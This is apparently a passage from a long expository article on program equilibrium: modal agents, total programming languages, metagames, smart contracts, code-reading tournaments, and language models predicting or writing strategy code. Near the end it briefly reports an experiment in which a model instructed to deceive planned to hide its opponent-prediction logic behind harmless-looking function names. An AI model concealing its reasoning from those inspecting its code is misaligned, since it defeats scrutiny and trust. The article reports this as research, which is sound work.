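This limits which opponents can exploit a modal agent. JustBot cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. It plays the same actions as FairBot against everyone, but a program that compares texts can exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact text and defecting against all others. No modal agent can exploit JustBot this way, because a modal agent that cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with JustBot.

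### Agents that consult no third program

Barasz and colleagues proved that no modal agent of rank 0, meaning one that refers to no third agent, can achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot. PrudentBot's reliance on DefectBot looks arbitrary, but a modal agent needs to refer to some third agent to do both.

This is because such an agent cannot distinguish the two opponents. Let X have rank 0 and suppose that X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X does, so PA must prove that X cooperates with FairBot. PA can then also prove that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates with X, just as it can prove that CooperateBot cooperates with X. Since X's formula refers only to its opponent's action against X, it gives the same result for both opponents, and X cooperates with CooperateBot.

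Barasz and colleagues showed that letting an agent reason about its own action adds no new agents of any rank. One such agent, proposed in the discussion below *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, cooperates if its opponent would cooperate given a proof that the agent cooperates and would defect given a proof that the agent defects. This agent defects against FairBot, although its test seems more natural than one that brings in DefectBot. At world 0 both proofs exist, so FairBot cooperates even given a proof that the agent defects, and this keeps the agent from cooperating at later worlds too. By the theorem about rank 0, no change to the formula could make the agent cooperate with FairBot while still defecting against CooperateBot.

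Consulting a third program makes an agent vulnerable to opponents that reward the wrong choice. PrudentBot does not dominate FairBot against all modal agents, although Arbital describes it as doing so. For example, one modal agent cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot passes this test and gets 2, while PrudentBot fails and gets 1. Barasz and colleagues state the general result that if two modal agents ever act differently against a modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

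### Opponents that take too long to prove

WaitFairBot(K) cooperates with a program if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that the program cooperates with it. PA+K is consistent for every K, so the first condition doesn't affect what WaitFairBot does. But that condition is false at every world from 0 to K, which makes it harder for other agents to prove that WaitFairBot cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues found that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to mutually cooperate with WaitFairBot(K) once K is large enough. They left out the proof because of its length, but a short one is possible using the numbered worlds. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot from world m on, and let K be at least m.

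1. At worlds 0 to K, WaitFairBot(K) defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does.
2. X's action at world K depends only on what happens at lower worlds, where the two opponents are indistinguishable. So X defects against WaitFairBot(K) at world K, as it would against DefectBot.
3. Above world K, WaitFairBot(K) cooperates only if X cooperated at every world from K up to the one below. X defected at world K, so WaitFairBot(K) defects at all higher worlds too.

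FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot from world 1 on, so they do not achieve cooperation with WaitFairBot(1) or any slower version. CooperateBot achieves cooperation with every version, but any opponent can exploit CooperateBot.

A stronger proof system only moves the problem to larger values of K. A FairBot that searches for its proof in PA+10 cooperates with WaitFairBot(K) for every K up to 9 and fails to cooperate for every K from 10 on. Simulators with a step limit have a similar weakness, but the players here have unlimited computing time and are limited instead by the strength of their axioms.

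### Other games and other programs

*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition to games with more than two actions, where an agent also has to know which player it is. Critch and colleagues suggest adding a third action, "encroachment", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. An agent could try to establish mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, and encroach only if both attempts fail. But in a game with several good outcomes, the agents also have to settle on one. Barasz and colleagues observed that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game, but they did not show how to resolve that game.

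The method also needs a formula for each player. A designer who writes PrudentBot can supply one, but Rice's theorem rules out a general way to obtain it from source code.

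## Languages in which every program halts

Organisers who cannot extract a usable description from arbitrary source code can instead require players to use a particular language. If that language is total, every program in it halts, so every match has an outcome and nobody has to check whether a submission will finish. However, a total language excludes some programs that always halt, including one that players would very much want.

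### From no loops to bounded loops

Tennenholtz's language is about as small as such a language can be. A program can store a probability distribution over actions, compare two items, branch on the result and play an action. Checking that a program is valid only requires checking that every branch ends in an action. The language has no loops, so a program never takes more steps than it has instructions.

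A program can compare the players' complete texts, but no instruction reads part of a text. In a two-player game, a program can therefore check only whether its opponent's text matches its own, and it treats all non-matching opponents alike. This means that two different programs can never cooperate in equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Row's program cooperates with a Column program that doesn't match it, it would also cooperate with a non-matching program that always defects, so Column would gain by switching to the program that always defects.

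*The complexity of loop programs* (Meyer and Ritchie, 1967) describes a much richer total language. Its programs work on registers that each hold a whole number of any size. They can copy one register into another, add one to a register, set it to zero, or repeat a block of instructions. The instruction LOOP X repeats the block as many times as the number in X when the loop begins. Changing X inside the block does not change the number of repetitions, so a loop that adds one to X on every pass doubles X and stops.

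These Loop programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. In the simplest case, one defines such a function by giving its value at 0 and a rule for computing its value at y + 1 from y and its value at y. Addition, multiplication and the xth prime number are all primitive recursive, and so is almost every other function in ordinary arithmetic. A number can encode a text, so a Loop program can examine its opponent's code symbol by symbol. A designer could write CliqueBot, Nakayama's kin-recognisers, Sim(N, D) and DUPOC(k) as Loop programs, because one can calculate beforehand how much work each will need.

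Meyer and Ritchie showed how to bound a Loop program's running time from its text alone, using the number of instructions and how deeply its loops are nested. With one level of loops, the basic bounding function is 2x. With two levels it is 2ˣ, and with three it is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. They remarked that a program with seven levels might as well contain an infinite loop, since for inputs above two it would not finish within the lifetime of the Milky Way. A tournament for Loop programs would therefore still need a time limit, even though every program halts.

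Some questions about Loop programs remain undecidable. For any program p and input i, there is a Loop program that runs p on i for as many steps as the opponent's source code has symbols, then defects if p has halted and cooperates otherwise. This player cooperates with every opponent exactly when p never halts on i. Therefore, no algorithm can tell which Loop programs cooperate with every opponent, although running one against a particular opponent always reveals its move.

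*Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (Turner, 1995) proposed a total language for teaching, and perhaps for professional use. A function may call itself only on a part of its input, such as a list without its first item, so the calls must end. Functions can also take other functions as inputs, so the language can express more functions than Loop programs can. It can express every function that can be proved total in Peano Arithmetic. Kurt Gödel had studied essentially this class of functions in a small language called System T.

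### Why a total language cannot run its own programs

Let L be a total language, and suppose that an algorithm can tell which texts are programs of L. A programmer working in an ordinary language can then write an interpreter, E, which takes the codes of two programs X and Y in L and outputs X(Y). E always halts on such a pair, because X does. Now use E to build a program K. Given the code of a program Y in L, K does the following:

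1. It runs E on the pair (Y, Y), which gives Y(Y).
2. It outputs the other action.

On any other input, K defects. K always halts, but it gives a different output from Y when both receive Y's code. This is true for every Y in L, so K is not in L. Every decidable total language therefore leaves out at least one program that always halts.

If L contained E, it would also contain K, as long as its programs can use an input twice, swap two actions and recognise which texts belong to L. L does not contain K, so it does not contain E either. *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* (Ding and Zhang, 2024) gives the same proof for functions on numbers, with "add one" in place of "output the other action".

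The proof assumes that an algorithm can recognise the programs of L. Without this condition, L could consist of all total programs. But no algorithm can tell which programs are total, so the organisers could not enforce this restriction.

A player only needs to know what its opponent will do against it, not what every program does on every input. But even that is impossible if programs in L can refer to their own code and include other programs as subroutines, because each player's contrary program is then in L too.

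Turner did not think the missing interpreter mattered much in practice. One can extend L to a stronger total language that contains an interpreter for L, then extend that language in the same way, and so on. In a program game, a player written in the second language could run every player written in the first, but not every player written in its own. This is much like Howard's hierarchy of step-limited simulators. Turner also noted that L may well contain its own compiler, because a compiler translates programs without running them. Similarly, players in L can search, edit and prove things about each other's code.

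Programs in these languages can also run each other under a step limit. Greg Brown (2024), in *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, wrote an interpreter for System T in System T that takes the limit, called fuel, as an extra input. If the fuel is at least the number of steps the program needs, the interpreter returns the program's result. The condensed version of the interpreter is 336 kibibytes long. Brown showed that no System T program can compute a sufficient amount of fuel from a program's code, because combining it with the interpreter would give an unrestricted interpreter, which cannot be written in System T.

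This means a simulator cannot succeed just by choosing its limit more cleverly. Unlike Sim(N, D), a simulator might read the opponent's code first and set a separate limit for each opponent. But if the simulator and its calculation of the limit are both in System T, so is the simulator's contrary program. With a high enough limit, the simulator would predict that program correctly, which is impossible, so the simulator must run out of steps.

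### Typed code

*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Matt Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presents a self-interpreter for System Fω, a total language with an elaborate system of types. Researchers had long taken the proof about E to mean that no total language could interpret itself in any useful sense. A type specifies what kind of input a program accepts and what kind of output it gives, and a type checker rejects programs in which these don't match. In Brown and Palsberg's encoding, the type of a program's code depends on the program's own type, so the type checker can reject the step in that proof that runs Y on Y's own code.

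How much this achieves depends on what counts as an interpreter. *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (Andrej Bauer, 2016) shows that nearly every total language with numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter under the same definition. Bauer admitted abusing the definition and asked for a better one. But the note also shows that a self-interpreter is impossible if programs are encoded as plain numbers.

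Ding and Zhang describe Brown and Palsberg's 2016 program as a "recogniser", which recovers a program from its representation. They consider a different kind of interpreter, which receives untyped text, checks the types itself and returns either the code of the result or an error message. They regard this as closer to how real interpreters work. The impossibility proof applies again to this kind of interpreter, provided the language can also combine the code of a program and the code of its input into the code of a single program.

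Typed code doesn't help in a program game. Every player has to accept every other player's code, so all players have the same type, that of a function from a player's code to an action. If an interpreter can turn the code of Y back into Y, then K can run Y on that same code and still pass the type checker, because Y accepts any player's code. K is therefore a valid player, which leads to the same contradiction as before. Giving the players different types would prevent this, but then some players couldn't read each other's code.

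### Programs that only halt against each other

Duclaux and colleagues require mutual halting, which lets a program run forever on inputs outside the permitted set. This allows a kind of player that cannot be written in a total language.

Let M be a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and simulates any other opponent with no step limit. M runs forever against an endless loop, so it is not total. But M forms a mutually halting set with the program that always cooperates, the program that always defects, and CliqueBot. Within this set, M cooperates with exactly those programs that cooperate with it. The contrary program for M is not in the set, because it and M would simulate each other forever.

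Mutual halting is a property of a whole set of programs, which makes it awkward to use as a rule of entry. Let M′ be M with an extra space in its code. M′ also forms a mutually halting set with the same three programs, but no mutually halting set can contain both M and M′, because each would simulate the other forever. The organisers would have to choose between two equally good programs. Any set of total programs is mutually halting, so this problem never arises with them.

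The organisers can confirm that a finite set is mutually halting by running every match and waiting for the results. But no algorithm can detect every set that isn't mutually halting. If one could, applying it to sets of a single program would reveal whether any given program halts on its own code. Duclaux and colleagues also study games in which a program receives a probability distribution over the permitted programs instead of the opponent's code. Each program must then halt on every such distribution, and the organisers can't check this by running every case because there are infinitely many.

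### Strategies that respond to strategies

Nigel Howard's metagames avoid endless loops without using a programming language at all. The players choose from finite lists of strategies, and each list refers only to an earlier one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the levels work for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

1. In the ordinary game, each player chooses C or D.
2. At the next level, Column may respond to Row's action. There are four ways to do this: always cooperate, always defect, imitate Row, or do the opposite of Row.
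3. At the level after that, Row may respond to Column's choice among these four strategies. Row now has 16 strategies, since each of the four responses can be C or D.

Every match has exactly one outcome. Row's strategy takes Column's strategy as input and returns an action, and Column's strategy then responds to that action. No strategy can respond to itself or to anything that responds to it.

With just the first two levels, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. The third level adds one in which both players cooperate and get 2 each. Column imitates Row, while Row cooperates if Column's strategy is to imitate and defects otherwise. If Column switches to always defecting, both defect and Column gets 1. If Column switches to either of the other two strategies, Row defects while Column cooperates, and Column gets 0. Row cannot gain by switching either, because Column imitates Row, so Row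 gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

Nigel Howard found that mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium at every higher level. The lists of strategies grow very quickly, and Column would have 65,536 at the next level. They remain finite, so a referee could in principle determine everything about the game. But the two players have different roles, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the theory does not settle who should be the imitator or which level the players should use.

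The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a strategy without levels, the constrained maximiser, which cooperates if the other player would cooperate in return and otherwise defects. Peter Danielson proposed a stricter one, reciprocal cooperation, which also requires that the other player would defect if the strategy itself defected. Against a player who always cooperates, Gauthier's strategy cooperates and gets 2, while Danielson's defects and gets 3. FairBot and PrudentBot differ in a similar way.

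As stated, neither strategy determines what happens when it meets a copy of itself, because what each copy would do depends on what the other would do. Danielson wrote programs that approximate both strategies and cooperate with their own copies, but at least the approximation to Gauthier's never reaches a move against some opponents. If two programs are each designed to do the opposite of the other, there are two consistent outcomes. One player exploits the other in both, and the programs have no way to coordinate on one outcome.

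Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, dealt with circular conditions by looking for fixed points instead of running the programs. Each player submits a decision tree whose branches depend on what the others do. An outcome is coherent if each player's action is the one their tree prescribes, given everyone's actions. A two-player Prisoner's Dilemma has only four outcomes to check, so the calculation always ends. It may find no coherent outcome, or more than one.

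This is a serious obstacle to cooperation. Suppose two such programs have mutual cooperation as their only coherent outcome, and neither player can gain by switching programs. Column's program must respond to D with D, or Row could get 3 by switching to a program that always defects. It also responds to C with C, because mutual cooperation is coherent. Column's program is therefore an imitator, and by the same argument so is Row's. But mutual defection is also a coherent outcome for two imitators, which contradicts the assumption. So only a pair of imitators could support cooperation in equilibrium, and the game would need a rule for which of their two outcomes counts.

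Nigel Howard's equilibrium avoids this ambiguity because Row responds to Column's strategy, not just Column's action. Row can tell an imitator from a player who always cooperates, even though both would cooperate with Row.

### Commitment devices and contracts

Economists have also studied conditional commitments without specifying a programming language. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, let each player choose a commitment device, and specify in advance how the devices respond to each other. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, three devices are enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. The table gives the actions, with Row's first:

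| | Column: always C | Column: always D | Column: match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: always C** | C, C | C, D | C, D |
| **Row: always D** | D, C | D, D | D, D |
| **Row: match** | D, C | D, D | C, C |

The "match" device is CliqueBot without any code. The table already specifies what it does, so it needs no text to compare, and there can be no endless loops or missing outcomes. Kalai and colleagues used devices of this kind to construct, for any two-player game, a single commitment game whose equilibria give all the feasible and individually rational payoffs of the original. The players can also decline to make any commitment. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends this approach to players with private information and also treats the devices as abstract objects.

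The working paper *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes, has each player write a contract that gives the player's action as a function of the Gödel numbers that encode the text of the other players' contracts. The function has to be definable, which means that a formula of arithmetic must specify the action for every possible number, but it does not have to be computable. For example, a contract could say "cooperate if the other contract's number is also the number of a program that halts on input 0, and otherwise defect". Either the program halts or it doesn't, so the contract always specifies an action, but no court could work out the action in every case.

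The equilibria that support cooperation don't need uncomputable contracts, because comparing two Gödel numbers is a simple calculation. If a player switched to an uncomputable contract anyway, its Gödel number would not match the expected number, and the other player's contract would prescribe punishment whether or not anyone could work out what the new contract requires.

The limit on total languages remains even if contracts can be uncomputable, because the proof about K relies only on every contract specifying an action. Suppose a formula could give the action of every contract against every other. We could then use it to define a contract that, given any contract's number, does the opposite of what that contract does when given its own number. Given its own number, the new contract would have to do the opposite of what it does, which is impossible. This result is closely related to Alfred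 Tarski's theorem that truth in arithmetic cannot be defined within arithmetic.

FairBot and the other modal agents are valid players in this setting. Whether a proof exists is an arithmetic question with a definite answer, so a contract that depends on that answer always specifies an action, even when the corresponding program would search forever.

### Payoffs and tolerance

One can judge these languages by the payoffs they support in equilibrium and by how well they handle partners whose designers wrote something different.

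| Language | Payoffs in equilibrium | Cooperation with differently written partners |
|---|---|---|
| **Tennenholtz's loop-free language** | All that are feasible without correlation and individually rational | None in equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
| **Loop programs** | At least the same, if programs can output probabilities | Padded copies, quick cooperators and other proof searchers |
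| **Nigel Howard's metagames** | Include mutual cooperation from the third level on | Wording is irrelevant, but the players must agree on roles |
| **Decision trees with coherent outcomes** | Mutual cooperation only if the rules choose between coherent outcomes | Wording is irrelevant |
| **Commitment devices** | All that are feasible and individually rational, for two players | Only as listed in advance |
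| **Definable contracts** | A folk theorem when there is no private information | Any contract that Peano Arithmetic can prove cooperates |

The loop-free language already does very well by the first test. A program that compares two texts can support almost any outcome that a more powerful program can, so the players lose little by giving up universal programming languages. The folk theorem does not require a program to predict an unfamiliar opponent.

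The second test separates the languages much more clearly. To cooperate with a stranger, a program has to do more with the opponent's code than compare it with a fixed text. Loop programs can do this, but not for every opponent. Definable contracts do better because they have no limit on the length of proofs, but they may be impossible to enforce. The metagames and decision trees avoid the problem of wording by leaving out the text. That works only if somebody has already translated each player's code into a strategy, which no general method can do for ordinary programs.

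### Two contract languages in use

The same choice arises in practice for smart contracts, which are programs that handle money on public ledgers. Other contracts can usually inspect and call them. Ethereum, the best-known network for smart contracts, allows unrestricted loops but charges for every instruction in a unit called gas. Whoever starts a transaction sets a limit on the gas it may use. If the gas runs out, the network stops the transaction and undoes its effects but keeps the fee.

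Gas is therefore a step limit in which each instruction has a price. A contract that calls another can restrict how much gas the call may use. If the call runs out, the caller receives a failure signal and can continue with the gas it kept back. This is enough to build something like Sim(N, D), with failure counting as defection. The limit has to be set carefully because the network has occasionally changed instruction prices, and a call that once fitted within a fixed allowance may no longer do so.

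If a referee contract ran a whole match on one shared gas allowance, a player could use up all the gas and cancel the match. That player could then threaten the other with cancellation, as under any rule that cancels unfinished matches. A referee can avoid this by giving each player a separate allowance and treating failure as defection.

Clarity, the contract language of the Stacks network, has no recursion, and its loops can only pass through lists whose maximum length is fixed in advance. Every program therefore halts, and one can calculate an upper bound on how much computation it will need before running it. The network still limits the computation in each block of transactions, because even a program that is certain to halt may take too long.

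Clarity contracts can call one another, but a contract cannot be re-entered while an earlier call to it is still in progress. Two contracts that tried to simulate each other would get an error instead of looping endlessly, so the players would still need a default action or some other way to cooperate. On Ethereum, the same two contracts would call each other until the gas ran out. Comparing program text is easier than simulation in both systems. A contract can obtain a hash of another contract's code, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. Clarity added this ability in its fourth version. A contract that cooperates only when the opponent's hash matches its own is a working CliqueBot.

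## How such programs have fared in tournaments and with language models

Most of the practical evidence about programs that read each other's source code comes from small tournaments organised by internet users. More recently, researchers have had language models read and write the programs.

### The 2013 tournament on LessWrong

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong, with a prize of half a bitcoin for the winner. Entrants wrote their programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to answer. It played one round against every other program but did not play against a copy of itself. Crashing counted as giving no answer, which always scored less than defecting.

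There were 21 entries, so each program played 20 games. Each would have scored 40 if all had cooperated and 20 if all had defected. The average was 29.4, and even the winner, Margaret Sy, scored only 39. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three programs ignored their opponent's code and chose at random. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, takes this as a sign that the attempts to analyse code had failed badly.

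But a single round per pair left a lot to luck. Three entrants had submitted identical programs that always cooperate, and these scored 24, 26 and 28. One participant therefore ran the whole tournament another 100 times, with these results:

| Entrant | Original score | Average of 100 reruns | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinn** | 33 | 37.1 | Cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators and defected against everyone else |
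| **selbram** | 34 | 36.2 | Simulated its opponent, but defected in every original game |
| **Margaret Sy** | 39 | 35.0 | Defected at random, 80% of the time |
| **BloodyShrimp** | 34 | 34.4 | Simulated its opponent |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | 36 | 32.5 | Defected at random, half the time |
| **rpglover64** | 38 | 32.0 | Defected at random, half the time |
| **Three unconditional cooperators** | 24 to 28 | 26.1 | Always cooperated |

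Defecting did better than choosing at random because many entries failed the easiest test, which was to defect against a program that always defects. One participant checked the programs that had cooperated with selbram's program and found that all but two would also have cooperated with one that always defects. Another entrant had noticed before the deadline that their program cooperated with a defector and defected against itself, but didn't bother to change it.

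At least seven of the 21 programs ignored the other player's code: four that chose at random and the three that always cooperated. The last-placed program searched its opponent's text for words such as "quine", "eval" and "thread". One entrant's program tried to recognise copies of itself, but this didn't help because no program in the tournament played its own copy. The entrant later told future players which word to put in their code to be recognised, so any program could pass the test by including that word.

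The longest programs mostly simulated their opponents, and they used timers to give up on slow ones. BloodyShrimp's program also defected if the opponent's source code changed size from one level of simulation to the next, which caught programs that passed on altered copies of themselves. The entrant nshepperd's variation on PrudentBot ran opponents in its own interpreter, but it crashed whenever the opponent used Scheme's built-in instruction for running code. Opponents that chose at random could mislead a simulator by cooperating in the simulation and then defecting in the match. A few entries had ways of dealing with this, and several participants thought that running each opponent a few times would have exposed most of the random ones.

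### What the timeouts did

Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, to lower the scores of opponents that tried to run it. HonoreDB's program had no timer, so it timed out and got 0.

This didn't raise Quinn's score and may have lowered it. HonoreDB's program had cooperated with selbram's, which defected, so Quinn might have got 3 points from that match instead of 1. Another participant had considered idling for 9.999 seconds before defecting, but others pointed out that any sensible simulator would have a timer and defect. Stalling therefore affected only careless opponents.

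Someone asked whether a second tournament should allow only primitive recursive functions, as in a Loop program. Another participant objected that this would stop entrants from simulating arbitrary opponents, which had been one of the most common approaches.

One participant had planned a program that would analyse the opponent's code rather than simply run it, but didn't finish it in time. The program would have treated any language feature it couldn't handle as a sign of defection. BloodyShrimp replied that this would lead to too many mutual defections to win against a field with many programs that copy their opponent's move.

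### Later tournaments

A second LessWrong tournament, in 2014, used a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. The 11 programs could not read each other's code, but they could run each other with any history of play they chose. They could avoid the endless regress by making each simulation concern a later round than the one before, so that the chain ended by round 100.

The organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times, eliminating the weaker programs in stages. The joint winners, CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot, both simulated their opponents to check whether they would punish a defection. They exploited those that would not and mostly cooperated with the rest. DavidMonRoBot also kept its own simulations short so that other programs could simulate it without running out of time.

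The prediction-market site Manifold later held an iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs could read and run each other. Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* reports that each program was a single line of JavaScript with at most 240 characters. The organiser received 62 submissions and disqualified 20, mostly for syntax errors and tampering with shared variables. Each of the remaining 42 played all the others and itself, so universal cooperation would have given each program 84 points. The average score was 59.5, and only the winning program, written by a user called Multicore, scored more than 84. It scored 85.

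Multicore's program worked as follows:

1. It simulated the opponent's next move.
2. It simulated the opponent's two moves after that, on the assumption that Multicore's program defected twice in a row.
3. If the simulated moves were C, D and D, it played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected.

An opponent that produces this pattern cooperates at first but punishes defection. The program thus cooperated with reciprocators and defected against programs that ignored its moves. Some opponents tried to detect simulation by checking for the name of the organiser's simulation function. Multicore avoided detection by using a separate simulation function that looked exactly like a real match.

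The second- and third-placed programs mainly used prepared responses to particular opponents. Some entries also cooperated only with players who had certain ID numbers, which helped most of the leading programs. Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without this help, and still came first when the results of 100 reruns were averaged.

Under the rules of Manifold's second tournament, a program that failed to answer scored 0 points and its opponent scored 3. This made stalling much more attractive than in 2013, because a defecting program that caused its rival to miss the deadline got 3 points instead of 1. The organiser supplied a simulation function with a time limit as protection, but Multicore found that the function regularly timed out even on simple opponents.

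### Which default did better

The tournament results don't show whether a program should cooperate or defect when it can't predict its opponent. In 2014, the program in third place defected if its simulation didn't finish, but so did one that never got past the first stage. Multicore's program cooperated if its simulation ended in an error. These programs also differed in many other ways. A proper test would run two versions of the same program, differing only in what they do when prediction fails, against the same opponents.

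The answer would still depend on those opponents. In the 2013 reruns, a program that had defected in every original game came second out of 21. In 2014, the program that always defected never got past the first stage, and in the Manifold tournament it came 26th out of 42. The 2013 tournament had a single round and many programs that cooperated with anyone, while the later two had repeated rounds and many programs that punished defection. Luck and programming errors don't affect the eight-program table of Duclaux and colleagues, but they chose the programs by hand.

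### Language models as readers of code

A language model can read an opponent's code without running it or searching for a formal proof. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* uses a benchmark called SPARC, a set of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, to measure how well this works. The model reads a strategy's Python code and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all of the first ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The strategies average 76 lines, and 85 of them involve chance.

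The strategies that the benchmark describes as human-written all come from the Axelrod library, a public collection for computer tournaments. But according to *A new preprint* (2025), a blog post about the library, its contributors trained some of its strategies by reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error.

To prevent the models from relying on revealing names, the experimenters also tested them on a version with comments removed and strategies renamed, and on another with nearly all names scrambled. These are the percentages of correct predictions for five of the 12 models, with the last three prompted to reason step by step before answering:

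| Model | Original code | Strategies renamed | Nearly all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| **Qwen 2.5 (7B)** | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning made the weaker models much more accurate. Mistral Small, for example, improved from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. Models were less accurate on strategies that involve chance, but the right answer for those strategies can depend on luck. A strategy that defects at random in 5% of rounds will still cooperate ten times in a row in about 60% of runs.

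These results are consistent with the theorem that every total procedure fails to predict at least one opponent. The library contains no contrary programs for these models, though one would be easy to write. It would query the model for its prediction and do the opposite. If the model's answers varied and it predicted cooperation with probability p, the program would cooperate with probability 1 − p. The model would be right with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

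SPARC is also easier than a program game, because every strategy finishes its ten rounds and none reads code. The experimenters found the correct answers by running the strategies. Reading code would be more useful against opponents that are too slow to run or that simulate the reader in return, but SPARC has no such opponents.

### Programs written by language models

In a second experiment, the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs for both players. Each pair of players met ten times, playing a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma at each meeting. From the second meeting on, the model saw the opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Each program could also read the opponent's current code during play. The experimenters told some players simply to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive when it helped. They ran the full series of ten meetings ten times for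 each pairing, and repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which players collect coloured coins on a grid.

The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first meeting and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, and many turned into variants of tit for tat, which needs only the history of play. The model still adapted to its opponents. A second model, GPT-4o, classified fewer than 10% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. So most of the prediction took place while the model was writing its next program rather than while the program was playing.

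In one Coin Game, a language model instructed to deceive worked out that its opponent always moved greedily towards a coin. The opponent's program checked the model's code, but only for a feature that made no difference. The model's new program copied the opponent's rule for choosing a move, used it to predict the next one, and picked the best reply. The model planned to hide this prediction behind harmless-looking function names. The prediction relied on the opponent's previous program, so it was reliable only while the opponent kept the same rule.

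The experimenters also tested whether models could write programs that cooperate with similar but not identical ones. DeepSeek-V3 wrote ten pairs of programs, writing each program without seeing its partner, and each pair played 20 rounds. The prompt suggested counting words such as "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" in the opponent's code and being cautious with long programs. It also suggested a reasonable fallback if the analysis was inconclusive, such as playing tit for tat, cooperating in the first round, or defecting if unsure.

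These programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of 306 cases where both players had cooperated in the previous round. Two independently written CliqueBots would almost certainly have defected throughout. But the comparison of code may not explain the cooperation, because tit for tat also keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation. The experiment also can't show which default a model would choose by itself, since the prompt suggested several.

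### Strategies written in plain English

Glass had players submit strategies in ordinary English instead of programs. In each round, one player decides whether to share a sum of money equally or take it all, and the other player makes no decision. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and determined what the deciding player's strategy required. It did this for every pairing of nine strategies, including each with itself.

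The winning strategy, Mirror, shares with exactly the players who would share with it. The model's decisions satisfied this rule in all nine of Mirror's pairings. But the same model decided what the other strategies would do, so the result shows that it was consistent but doesn't show that it could predict independent players. When Mirror met itself, sharing and taking both satisfied the rule, and the model chose sharing.

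The strategy that always took the money came last, because only the one that always shared shared with it. Glass's payoffs favour cooperation more than Howard's do. In Glass's game, receiving a share is worth about five times what a player gives up by sharing, while in Howard's the other player's cooperation is worth only twice what a player gives up by cooperating. The higher ratio also makes misunderstandings more harmful. A proof searcher that can't recognise a cooperator always takes its default action, but a language model may misread a cooperative document as an exploitative one. The player who wrote the document then loses about five times what the other would have given up by sharing.

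In these language-model experiments, players could read each other's full text, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* acknowledges may be unrealistic. Duclaux and colleagues studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which programs received only probabilities for which opponent they were facing. More precise information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in simulated populations.
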